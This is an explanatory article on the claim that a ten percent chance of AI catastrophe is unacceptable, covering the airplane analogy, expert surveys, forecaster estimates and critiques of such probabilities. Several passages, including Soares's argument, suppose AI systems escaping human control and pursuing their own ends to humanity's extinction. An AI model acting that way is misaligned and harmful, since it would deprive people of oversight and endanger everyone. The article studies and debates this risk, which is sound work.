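# The argument that a ten percent chance of AI catastrophe is unacceptable

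## The argument, its origin and its premises

According to the ten percent argument, a chance of about one in ten that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe is enough to make the present course of AI development unacceptable. People can make this argument without thinking disaster is likely, as long as they think the risk is far higher than anyone would accept elsewhere. They usually illustrate this by comparing it to the risk people would accept on an airplane.

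The best-known version is *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin 2023), a guest essay in the New York Times of 24 March 2023. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. They asked readers whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it warned of a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board. In a 2022 survey, they wrote, half of the more than 700 researchers had put the chance of human extinction from AI, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 percent or more. They said the companies building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were nevertheless racing "to put all of humanity on that plane."

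Harris and Raskin had already used the plane image in a talk to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In The Singju Post's transcript, the speaker gives the statistic, repeats it, and immediately turns to the plane. The wording is stronger than in the Times. The speaker attributes the estimate to half of "AI researchers" without mentioning a survey sample, and refers only to extinction, leaving out lesser but permanent disasters. The group's own page for the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), has the same strong wording.

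The argument also appeared on television that week. *Transcript* (WilliamKiely, 2023), posted on 23 March, records an NBC Nightly News interview in which the anchor, Lester Holt, cited the survey and asked Raskin for his own view of the odds. "I don't know!" Raskin answered. Holt found that scary, and Raskin replied with the analogy of the airplane and its worried engineers. "Leave me at the gate!" said Holt. The exchange shows how the argument works, since the number came from the researchers rather than Raskin, and Holt drew the conclusion himself. Later users have simplified the argument further. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026), a newsletter post of 30 November, a stewardess gives the warning and one Nobel laureate's estimate replaces the survey.

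Similar comparisons appeared earlier. In 2017 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan, quoted by Monroe in *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*, likened a 5 percent chance of catastrophic warming to a one-in-20 chance of a plane crash. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put humanity's chance of not surviving the next hundred years at one in six, the odds of Russian roulette. The cosmologist Martin Rees had judged that game "blazingly foolish" in 2003, as Lofthouse (2020) recalled in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*.

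### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Qualified people put the chance of AI catastrophe at ten percent or more.
2. Elsewhere, nobody accepts such a chance of death for everyone exposed.
3. AI does not differ from those other cases in any way that matters.
4. So the present course of AI development is unacceptable.
5. So people must act to change it.

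Harari and colleagues also supported the second premise with examples other than the airplane. They pointed out that drug companies may not sell a medicine without rigorous safety checks, and that biotech labs may not release new viruses to impress shareholders. These examples rely on rules that societies already enforce, whereas the airplane example relies on what a reader would choose. Drug rules also put the burden of proof on the maker, who has to show that the product is safe even if no one has shown that it is dangerous.

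The essay gives the third premise much less support. It moves from drugs and viruses to AI with the word "likewise", and later addresses two possible differences. One is that AI might help to defeat cancer or solve the climate crisis. The authors reply that the height of the "skyscraper of benefits" does not matter if the foundation collapses. That is true if it collapses, but a ten percent estimate leaves a ninety percent chance that it holds, which the reply does not address. The other difference is rivalry with China. The authors reply that releasing uncontrolled AI could itself cause the West to lose.

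The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the listener will take qualified people's belief in a ten percent risk as a reason to hold a similar belief, even though their believing it does not make it true. The engineers are also divided. If the half who don't give the ten percent estimate see no danger, a passenger who averages the two views would put the chance of a crash at 5 percent. Hardly anyone would board at 5 percent either. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gets the same reaction with 1 percent. In his example, a passenger is in a taxi with two close family members, and the driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not depend on the ten percent figure, since a listener can cut the experts' number considerably and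 still refuse to board.

The last step, from "unacceptable" to action, requires an action that would lower the risk, and the first four lines do not supply one. The airline passenger can stay at the gate. The Times essay called on world leaders to "buy time" for institutions to catch up, and asked for AI to move at a speed that allowed people to get it right. On NBC, Harris conceded that asking a single company to pause was unrealistic and pointed to the nuclear test ban as a model for getting all the companies to agree. Both proposals are fairly modest compared with the image of a doomed plane. Someone could fully accept line 4 and still dispute whether either would help.

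Other writers start from a lower probability and ask for less. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes a 1 percent chance that the next decade will bring technology that humanity might not survive, and concludes that this risk warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. This conclusion is easier to accept than a demand that an industry change course.

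### Catastrophe, credence and expected value

In this argument, an AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 6 percent, and the chance of permanent loss of control without extinction at 4 percent, puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent but the chance that everyone dies at only 6 percent. The talk's wording makes it easy to confuse the two figures, as does the airplane analogy, in which a crash corresponds only to extinction.

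Small changes in the definition can greatly change the estimate. Rees had put the chance of a collapse of civilization in this century at one in two, against Ord's one in six. Ord told Lofthouse that the two were "estimating different things", because Rees counted collapses from which people might recover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. His estimate may well also include outcomes short of a permanent disaster.

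A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes something, as opposed to a measured frequency. If 10 out of 100 flights of some aircraft had crashed, the crash rate would be 10 percent, and anyone who counted would get the same answer. No such count exists for AI catastrophes, so a researcher who gives one a 10 percent chance is reporting a credence, meaning she finds it as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. A colleague with the same evidence may put it at 1 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI researchers call a person's credence in AI catastrophe their p(doom), where p stands for probability.

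Engineers work with both kinds of number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an engineer can treat a component's failure rate as known if the component has a long, well-documented record of use, but experts' estimates for a new type of component need continual revision. The engineers in the airplane question might be giving either kind. A reader used to commercial flying will probably assume they are giving a known failure rate, but the AI survey could only collect expert estimates.

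Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take a 10 percent chance that all eight billion people die and a 90 percent chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 8 billion + 0.9 × 0, or 800 million. This figure is an average, not a possible outcome, and it lets someone compare the gamble with other gambles or with a sure thing. The calculation also applies to line 5. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He offered this as a reason to work on the problem, while saying that he did not know how worried to be.

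### Three meanings of "unacceptable"

The word "unacceptable" in line 4 can mean that the gamble's expected harm outweighs its expected benefit, that imposing the gamble on other people is wrong, or that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. People who use the argument seldom say which they mean, and each meaning requires different evidence.

On the first meaning, one weighs 800 million expected deaths against the expected benefits of AI. The acceptable chance of catastrophe then depends on the size of those benefits, and could in principle be lower or higher than ten percent. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product, though he declines to call such a risk forbidden on that calculation alone.

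Some people think that counting expected deaths gives too little weight to very large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so a decision maker who counts every death equally has to prefer the second gamble. This rules out choosing the first gamble to be surer of avoiding the large accident. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths must count it as a greater loss from the start or judge the gamble by some other rule.

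The second meaning concerns who takes the risk and who bears it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had this in mind when he said that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Playing Russian roulette with your own life is foolish, but playing it with somebody else's is a different sort of wrong, which good odds do not excuse. Häggström notes that the reckless taxi driver in his analogy asks the passengers first, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

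*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) reports that many philosophers accept a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm but have trouble saying what it covers. Driving through a town slightly raises the chance of death for everyone who lives there, and if each resident could forbid that, nobody could drive. The right must therefore sometimes give way, but philosophers don't agree on when. The hard cases involve very small risks, and a ten percent chance of death is far larger. Consent is a harder problem, because giving every person on Earth a veto over AI would amount to a ban, as it would for any project that affects everyone. Häggström instead asks for democratic consent, from voters who know about the risk and have had the chance to vote on it.

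The third meaning is a ceiling. Safety regulators routinely use ceilings, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the decision framework of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes one. Above a certain level, the regulator treats a risk as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", barring exceptional reasons. Below that level, it weighs costs and benefits. For ordinary people whom an activity endangers for the sake of society as a whole, the ceiling is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. A ten percent chance of extinction spread evenly over a decade is about 1 percent a year, roughly a hundred times that ceiling.

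The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose proposal Häggström discusses, calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Such a limit needs to specify whether it covers all of AI development or each new model separately. If each new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

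Which of the three meanings applies depends on the facts. If AI would save more than 800 million lives in expectation, the first complaint fails and the other two stand. If every person on Earth freely agreed to the gamble, the complaint about imposition would fail, but the expected deaths and the ceiling would not change. In the airplane case nobody has to choose among the meanings, because a trip is worth little next to a life, an airline that hid such odds would wrong its passengers, and no aviation authority would let the plane take off. Holt could say "Leave me at the gate!" without knowing which of these reasons moved him. With AI the potential benefits are much larger and no authority has set the ceiling, so a person who uses the argument has to choose which meaning they intend.

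### Between near certainty and detailed estimates

The ten percent argument requires much less certainty than the claim that AI disaster is close to certain. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make that stronger claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. To accept the title, a reader has to be nearly sure of every step, including that the builders will fail to make the AI care. A reader who thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are probably wrong may still give them at least a one in ten chance of being right.

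AI researchers compare their p(doom) estimates and argue over whether 10, 20 or 25 percent is most accurate. These differences hardly matter to the ten percent argument, since people would refuse to board a plane with any of these chances of crashing. Ord, who put the risk from AI at one in ten, similarly argued that a reader who thought it was one in a hundred should still treat it as a key global priority.

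The complaints against the estimates still apply to this middle position. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like ten percent "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Line 1 of the argument rests on such figures. Using them only to show that the risk is not small requires less accuracy, but they must still provide some evidence about the risk. A person can also act with very little confidence in any number. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how much he ought to worry and the stakes were so high.

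The argument returned to the news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above ten percent. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

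## Where the ten percent figure comes from

Hubinger's figure is his own estimate, but Harari, Harris and Raskin relied on a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022 and has repeated since. The claim that half of AI researchers see a ten percent risk usually comes from the same survey.

### The 2022 survey

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, in 2021. It got 738 replies, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17 percent.

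To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. The ten percent figure comes from a question about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent.

In May 2023, Mathias Sundin, who writes for the news site Warp News, checked the claim against the survey in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Sundin reported that 162 people had answered this question and that 81 of them had put the risk at 10 percent or higher. Harris's talk and a Time article by the physicist Max Tegmark presented those 81 people as "half of AI researchers". The New York Times essay applied the same fraction to all of the more than 700 people surveyed, most of whom never saw the question.

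If AI Impacts picked the 162 people at random from the 738 who replied, the sampling error is about eight percentage points either way, so the share among all 738 is probably between 42 and 58 percent. The choice of question matters more. AI Impacts gave another random group nearly the same question but widened the cause from a failure of control to any "future AI advances". By Sundin's count, 149 people answered, and their median was 5 percent.

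The wider question should have the higher median, because every catastrophe that comes from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe that comes from AI. AI Impacts suggests two explanations for the reversal. It may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or it may be the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find an event more probable when a description makes it easier to picture. Noise looks less likely since 2023, when the medians were again 10 percent for the question about control and 5 percent for the general question. Mentioning a loss of control seems to raise people's estimates, and the campaigners quoted the version that mentions it. Sundin's complaint about this choice is partly justified.

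The claim has better support elsewhere in the survey. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). It then asked them to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sundin counted 559 answers, of which 48 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave it no chance.

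That is close to half, from more than three times as many people. However, the question includes extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and it is conditional on the machines existing. Someone who answered 10 percent but thought such machines had only a 50 percent chance of ever existing would put the overall risk from them at 5 percent.

The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, but the mean was 14 percent because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share of respondents who put an extremely bad outcome at 50 percent or more rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. The airplane passenger who averaged the engineers' views and got 5 percent was too optimistic, since the researchers' answers average nearly three times that. Ten percent therefore falls between the median and the mean.

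The same respondents were hopeful on the whole, giving an extremely good outcome a mean probability of 24 percent. Sundin points out that 110 people gave such an outcome at least an even chance, while 50 said the same of an extremely bad one. He jokes that the survey could equally support the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" These results don't necessarily refute the ten percent argument, but an audience that hears only the risk figure would probably not guess that the respondents expected more good than harm.

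### The response-rate dispute

Sundin's main objection is that the quoted question had a response rate of 4 percent (162 of 4,271). He argues that nobody should draw far-reaching conclusions from it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who fact-checked the same claim in 2023, was also unconvinced by the survey.

The 4 percent figure is misleading, though, because it counts people who never saw the question as if they had declined to answer it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. In the 2023 survey, which worked in much the same way, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Because AI Impacts assigned questions at random, the people who got any one question should resemble everyone who took the survey. The relevant response rates are therefore the overall ones, 17 percent in 2022 and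 15 percent in 2023. Grace cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, with rates of around 10 percent expected for very large invitation lists.

More than four in five researchers did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. A researcher who worries about extinction has more reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI. Grace's team tried to prevent this bias by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first appeared on the third page of questions, and 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey.

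Better evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. If worried specialists had raised the overall median, the median without them should have been lower.

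The effects of known differences in participation partly cancel out. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia also took part less often than average, and they gave higher estimates of the risk.

Nearly all of this defends the median of 5 percent, which is the result Grace cares about. The claim that half of researchers say ten percent or more has to be checked separately. In 2023, about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Suppose the same was true of the 162 people in 2022, that everyone with this interest answered 10 percent or more, and that none of them belonged in the sample. Removing those 16 people is a fairly harsh correction, and it would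 still leave 65 out of 146, or 45 percent.

Bias could also arise if people decline to take the survey because they dislike the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take the 2023 survey because of its framing. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, objected that the scenarios were unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do and when, and called such vague notions a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace acknowledges that some people refuse for such reasons. A tiny informal poll suggested to her that they might make up a tenth of nonrespondents, though she doubts the share is that high. Even if it were, they could not change the results much.

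Grace concedes that the question covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, so nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 10 percent is for everyone dying. She thinks the share may be low, partly because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. This barely weakens the ten percent argument, since losing control of the future for good also counts as an AI catastrophe. But it means the survey can't support the popular claim that half of researchers think AI may well "kill us all".

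### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

The next survey, in October 2023, was much larger. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more.

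This time almost everyone who finished the survey got some version of the extinction question. AI Impacts kept the two wordings from 2022 and added a third, which asked about the next 100 years. The general version, which set no deadline and didn't mention control, received 1,321 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The median for the 100-year version was also 5 percent. The 100-year limit apparently made little difference, perhaps because respondents who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century.

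The figure ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on how the question was worded, but wording affected other answers in the same survey far more. Respondents expected an even chance by 2047 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they are 69 years apart. They also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no special skill at forecasting.

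The risk estimates also barely moved when other forecasts did. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median chance of extinction or something similar stayed at 5 percent on the general question and 10 percent on the question about control. Perhaps researchers think the danger depends on how people build such machines and hardly at all on when. People may also write "5 percent" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

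Some evidence supports the second reading. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than people who were asked in the usual way. At that ratio, an answer of 5 percent would become roughly 1 in 20 million.

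Grace doubts that the AI researchers' answers would shrink like this. She argues that someone who wants to write a whole number, and whose real estimate is one in a million, would put 0 or 1 rather than 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not, and we would expect lower figures if more thought exposed a mistake. Both points are reasonable, but asking AI researchers the "1 in X" question would be a better test and easy to do.

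AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and published it in September 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that it covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander expects that the numbers would be higher today.

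He may be right, but "over half" does not by itself show a rise. The highest figure in 2023 was already 51 percent, and all versions of the extinction question share the wording Alexander quotes. Opinion has shifted a good deal if over half gave at least 10 percent on the general question, where the median used to be 5 percent, but it has changed very little since 2022 if the result comes from the question about control.

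### What researchers worry about most

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports what looks like the opposite result. A team there asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, let them answer in their own words, and sorted the replies by hand. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, and the team concluded that AI researchers are not especially concerned about it.

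The two results are compatible. A researcher could think AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century and be almost certain that it will fill the internet with convincing lies within a few years. She may well answer "misinformation" when the London team asks what worries her most, but she would still answer "10" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. She would then belong to the 97 percent in one survey and to the worried half in the other.

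The London survey's open question asks each respondent to name a single concern, so a danger that everybody ranked second would score zero. The survey therefore cannot show how many researchers find a catastrophe plausible. The AI Impacts surveys instead ask how likely a particular danger is. Even people who never otherwise think about that danger give a number, so the results do not show how many researchers worry about a catastrophe.

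Grace and colleagues' own results fit this reading. More than half of their respondents thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI increasing misinformation, strengthening authoritarian control and worsening inequality. The ten percent argument depends on how likely researchers think catastrophe is, rather than on what worries them most, just as a passenger cares more about the chance of a crash than about the engineers' main worry. But anyone who uses the AI Impacts figures to show that the profession is alarmed has to account for the London survey.

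The London survey also had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey, which Sundin criticized for having few responses. Grace puts the London rate at 4 percent, and this time the figure is for the whole survey. A critic who dismisses the ten percent figure because few people responded cannot consistently rely on the 3 percent figure.

### Forecasters, safety specialists and chatbots

The lowest estimates come from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. By the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth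 of humanity, the medians were 12 percent for AI specialists and about 2 percent for superforecasters.

This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with line 1 of the argument. Superforecasters are also qualified, though in a different way from AI researchers, and the two groups still disagreed after months of debate. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The tournament also took place before most of the recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 panel in which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. People who expect fast progress could still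 think extinction very unlikely, but it would be rash to assume that superforecasters would give the same 0.38 percent estimate today.

People who work on the problem are at the other end. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. These people know the arguments better than almost anyone, but many of them chose this work because they already thought the risk was high, so their median is weak evidence of what an impartial expert would conclude.

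The Harvard audience's median answer before the event began was between 40 and 60 percent. The organizers attributed much of the gap between this and the 2023 survey to who had chosen to attend, although they had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question's description of AI advances, and AI had progressed for more than two years since the survey. The audience's median estimate was more than a hundred times the superforecasters'. That difference matters much more than whether 38 or 51 percent of conference authors say "ten percent".

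Some ten percent figures refer to much milder events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how much harm various AI risks would cause over five years. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent. "Catastrophe" in this study covers harms far smaller than extinction, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. Using them to support the airplane comparison would replace the crash with a less severe event.

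For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general extinction question, five times each. They typically answered about 10 percent, twice the researchers' median. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgments, since the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including the published polls, and choices their developers made in training them. A chatbot asked to check the ten percent figure may therefore just repeat it from its training data.

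### Individual estimates

Public debate depends at least as much on what a few well-known people have said. The press often prints their numbers side by side, usually without the conditions attached to them. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent covers the next three decades. Hubinger's estimate covers a much shorter period. McGreevy (2026) reported it on 9 September 2026 in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, after a colleague of Hubinger's had resigned and accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

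| Person | Date | Estimate | Time horizon | Outcome | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported October 2025 | 10–20% | Three decades | Human extinction | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | None given | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Reported September 2026 | Up to 20% | None given | Human extinction | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | One decade | Human extinction | McGreevy |
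| Geoffrey Irving | Reported 2026 | About 50% | None given | Human extinction | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | 70% | Three years | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

Ranking these people by their percentages is misleading because their estimates cover different periods. Hubinger's "over 10 percent" looks lower than the top of Hinton's range, but it covers ten years rather than thirty. If the risk is 10 percent in each decade, the chance of surviving three decades is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, which leaves a 27 percent chance of extinction. On that assumption, Hubinger is more pessimistic than Hinton. But Hubinger might think that nearly all the danger falls in the next ten years, in which case the two could roughly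 agree.

Williams's 70 percent figure assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow down. If he thought they were likely to act, his overall estimate could be far lower. Amodei's 25 percent is for a vaguer outcome, so it does not necessarily mean that he considers extinction more likely than Musk does.

Even one person's estimate can vary between occasions. In describing Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, Alexander quotes a much wider range from him, 10 to 50 percent. Alexander also quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who gave a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Christiano's estimate isn't tied to a date, because the period it covers starts whenever such AI arrives.

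The table is also not a fair sample of expert opinion. Researchers who see no danger seldom give a number, and reporters have little reason to print one. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried. That isn't a percentage, so he isn't in the table. The table does show that people inside AI companies also give large estimates. Hubinger and Amodei work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told reporters that the chance of extinction was at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

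### What to say in place of "half of AI researchers"

In surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, between two-fifths and just over half of those who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, depending on the question. This wording is more accurate than "half of AI researchers" because it specifies who answered, shows that the share varied with the question, and doesn't equate permanent disempowerment with death. Anyone citing the figure should add that the typical answer was 5 percent on most versions of the question in 2022 and 2023.

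Saying "5 percent" from the start would be simpler and would barely weaken the argument. The 5 percent median also has better support than the claim about half of researchers, since it held up across several wordings and among people who had barely thought about the subject. But it leaves out the superforecasters, whose median was more than ten times lower. Whether any of these numbers should guide a decision is a separate question. Grace herself puts little weight on the precise values, and told New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

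## Whether a probability without data can support a decision

Even Grace's "non-minuscule risk" is a claim about probability, and critics ask how anyone could know it. It isn't based on counting past cases, as an airline's crash rate is. Nobody has a tested model of how an AI catastrophe would happen, or a way to check whether someone who puts the chance at ten percent is good at predicting such things. If the critics are right, line 1 of the argument expresses only how afraid some people are, and an industry should not have to change its plans because of that fear.

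### Three ways to justify a forecast

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic of a probability by counting past cases, deducing it from a model, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment, and that all of these fail for AI.

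Estimating a probability by counting requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city. Choosa different set of drivers might shift its estimate by 20 percent, which is still accurate enough to sell insurance. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from any of these whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties in the forecast.

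Scientists can deduce a credible probability even for a disaster nobody has seen, such as an asteroid impact that darkens the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would have this effect. But asteroids follow known physics, whereas the risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power an AI would need to match a human brain, but those estimates have no bearing on whether people could control it.

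A model of AI risk would also have to draw on several other fields. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Exposure is what people stand to lose, here everyone's lives. Hazard is whatever does the damage, and vulnerability is how easily it can do so. Benthall complains that the warnings are vague about hazard and vulnerability. If the hazard is a virus that somebody designs with AI's help, the relevant facts come from biology and public health, where AI researchers have no special knowledge. This weakens the comparison with engineers, who understand both the part that might fail and what happens to the plane when it does.

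The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have a good record, but a good record on elections is no evidence that someone can tell a 1 percent risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and those disagreements hardly hurt G's score. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F would score better.

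This result is a much weaker objection to an estimate of ten percent. In Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, the number of forecasts required is proportional to one over the fourth power of G's minimum. Raising the minimum from 1 percent to 10 percent therefore cuts the number by a factor of ten thousand, to roughly ten thousand forecasts. Few people make that many, but if a large group habitually said "10 percent" when it should have said "1 percent", its scores on ordinary questions would eventually reveal the error. Skill on ordinary questions may still not carry over to AI.

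Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published numbers to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens also receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster may report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons for underestimates too, but leave them out because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their own numbers. That rule is fair in a debate about legislation, but less useful to someone who wants to know how large the risk is.

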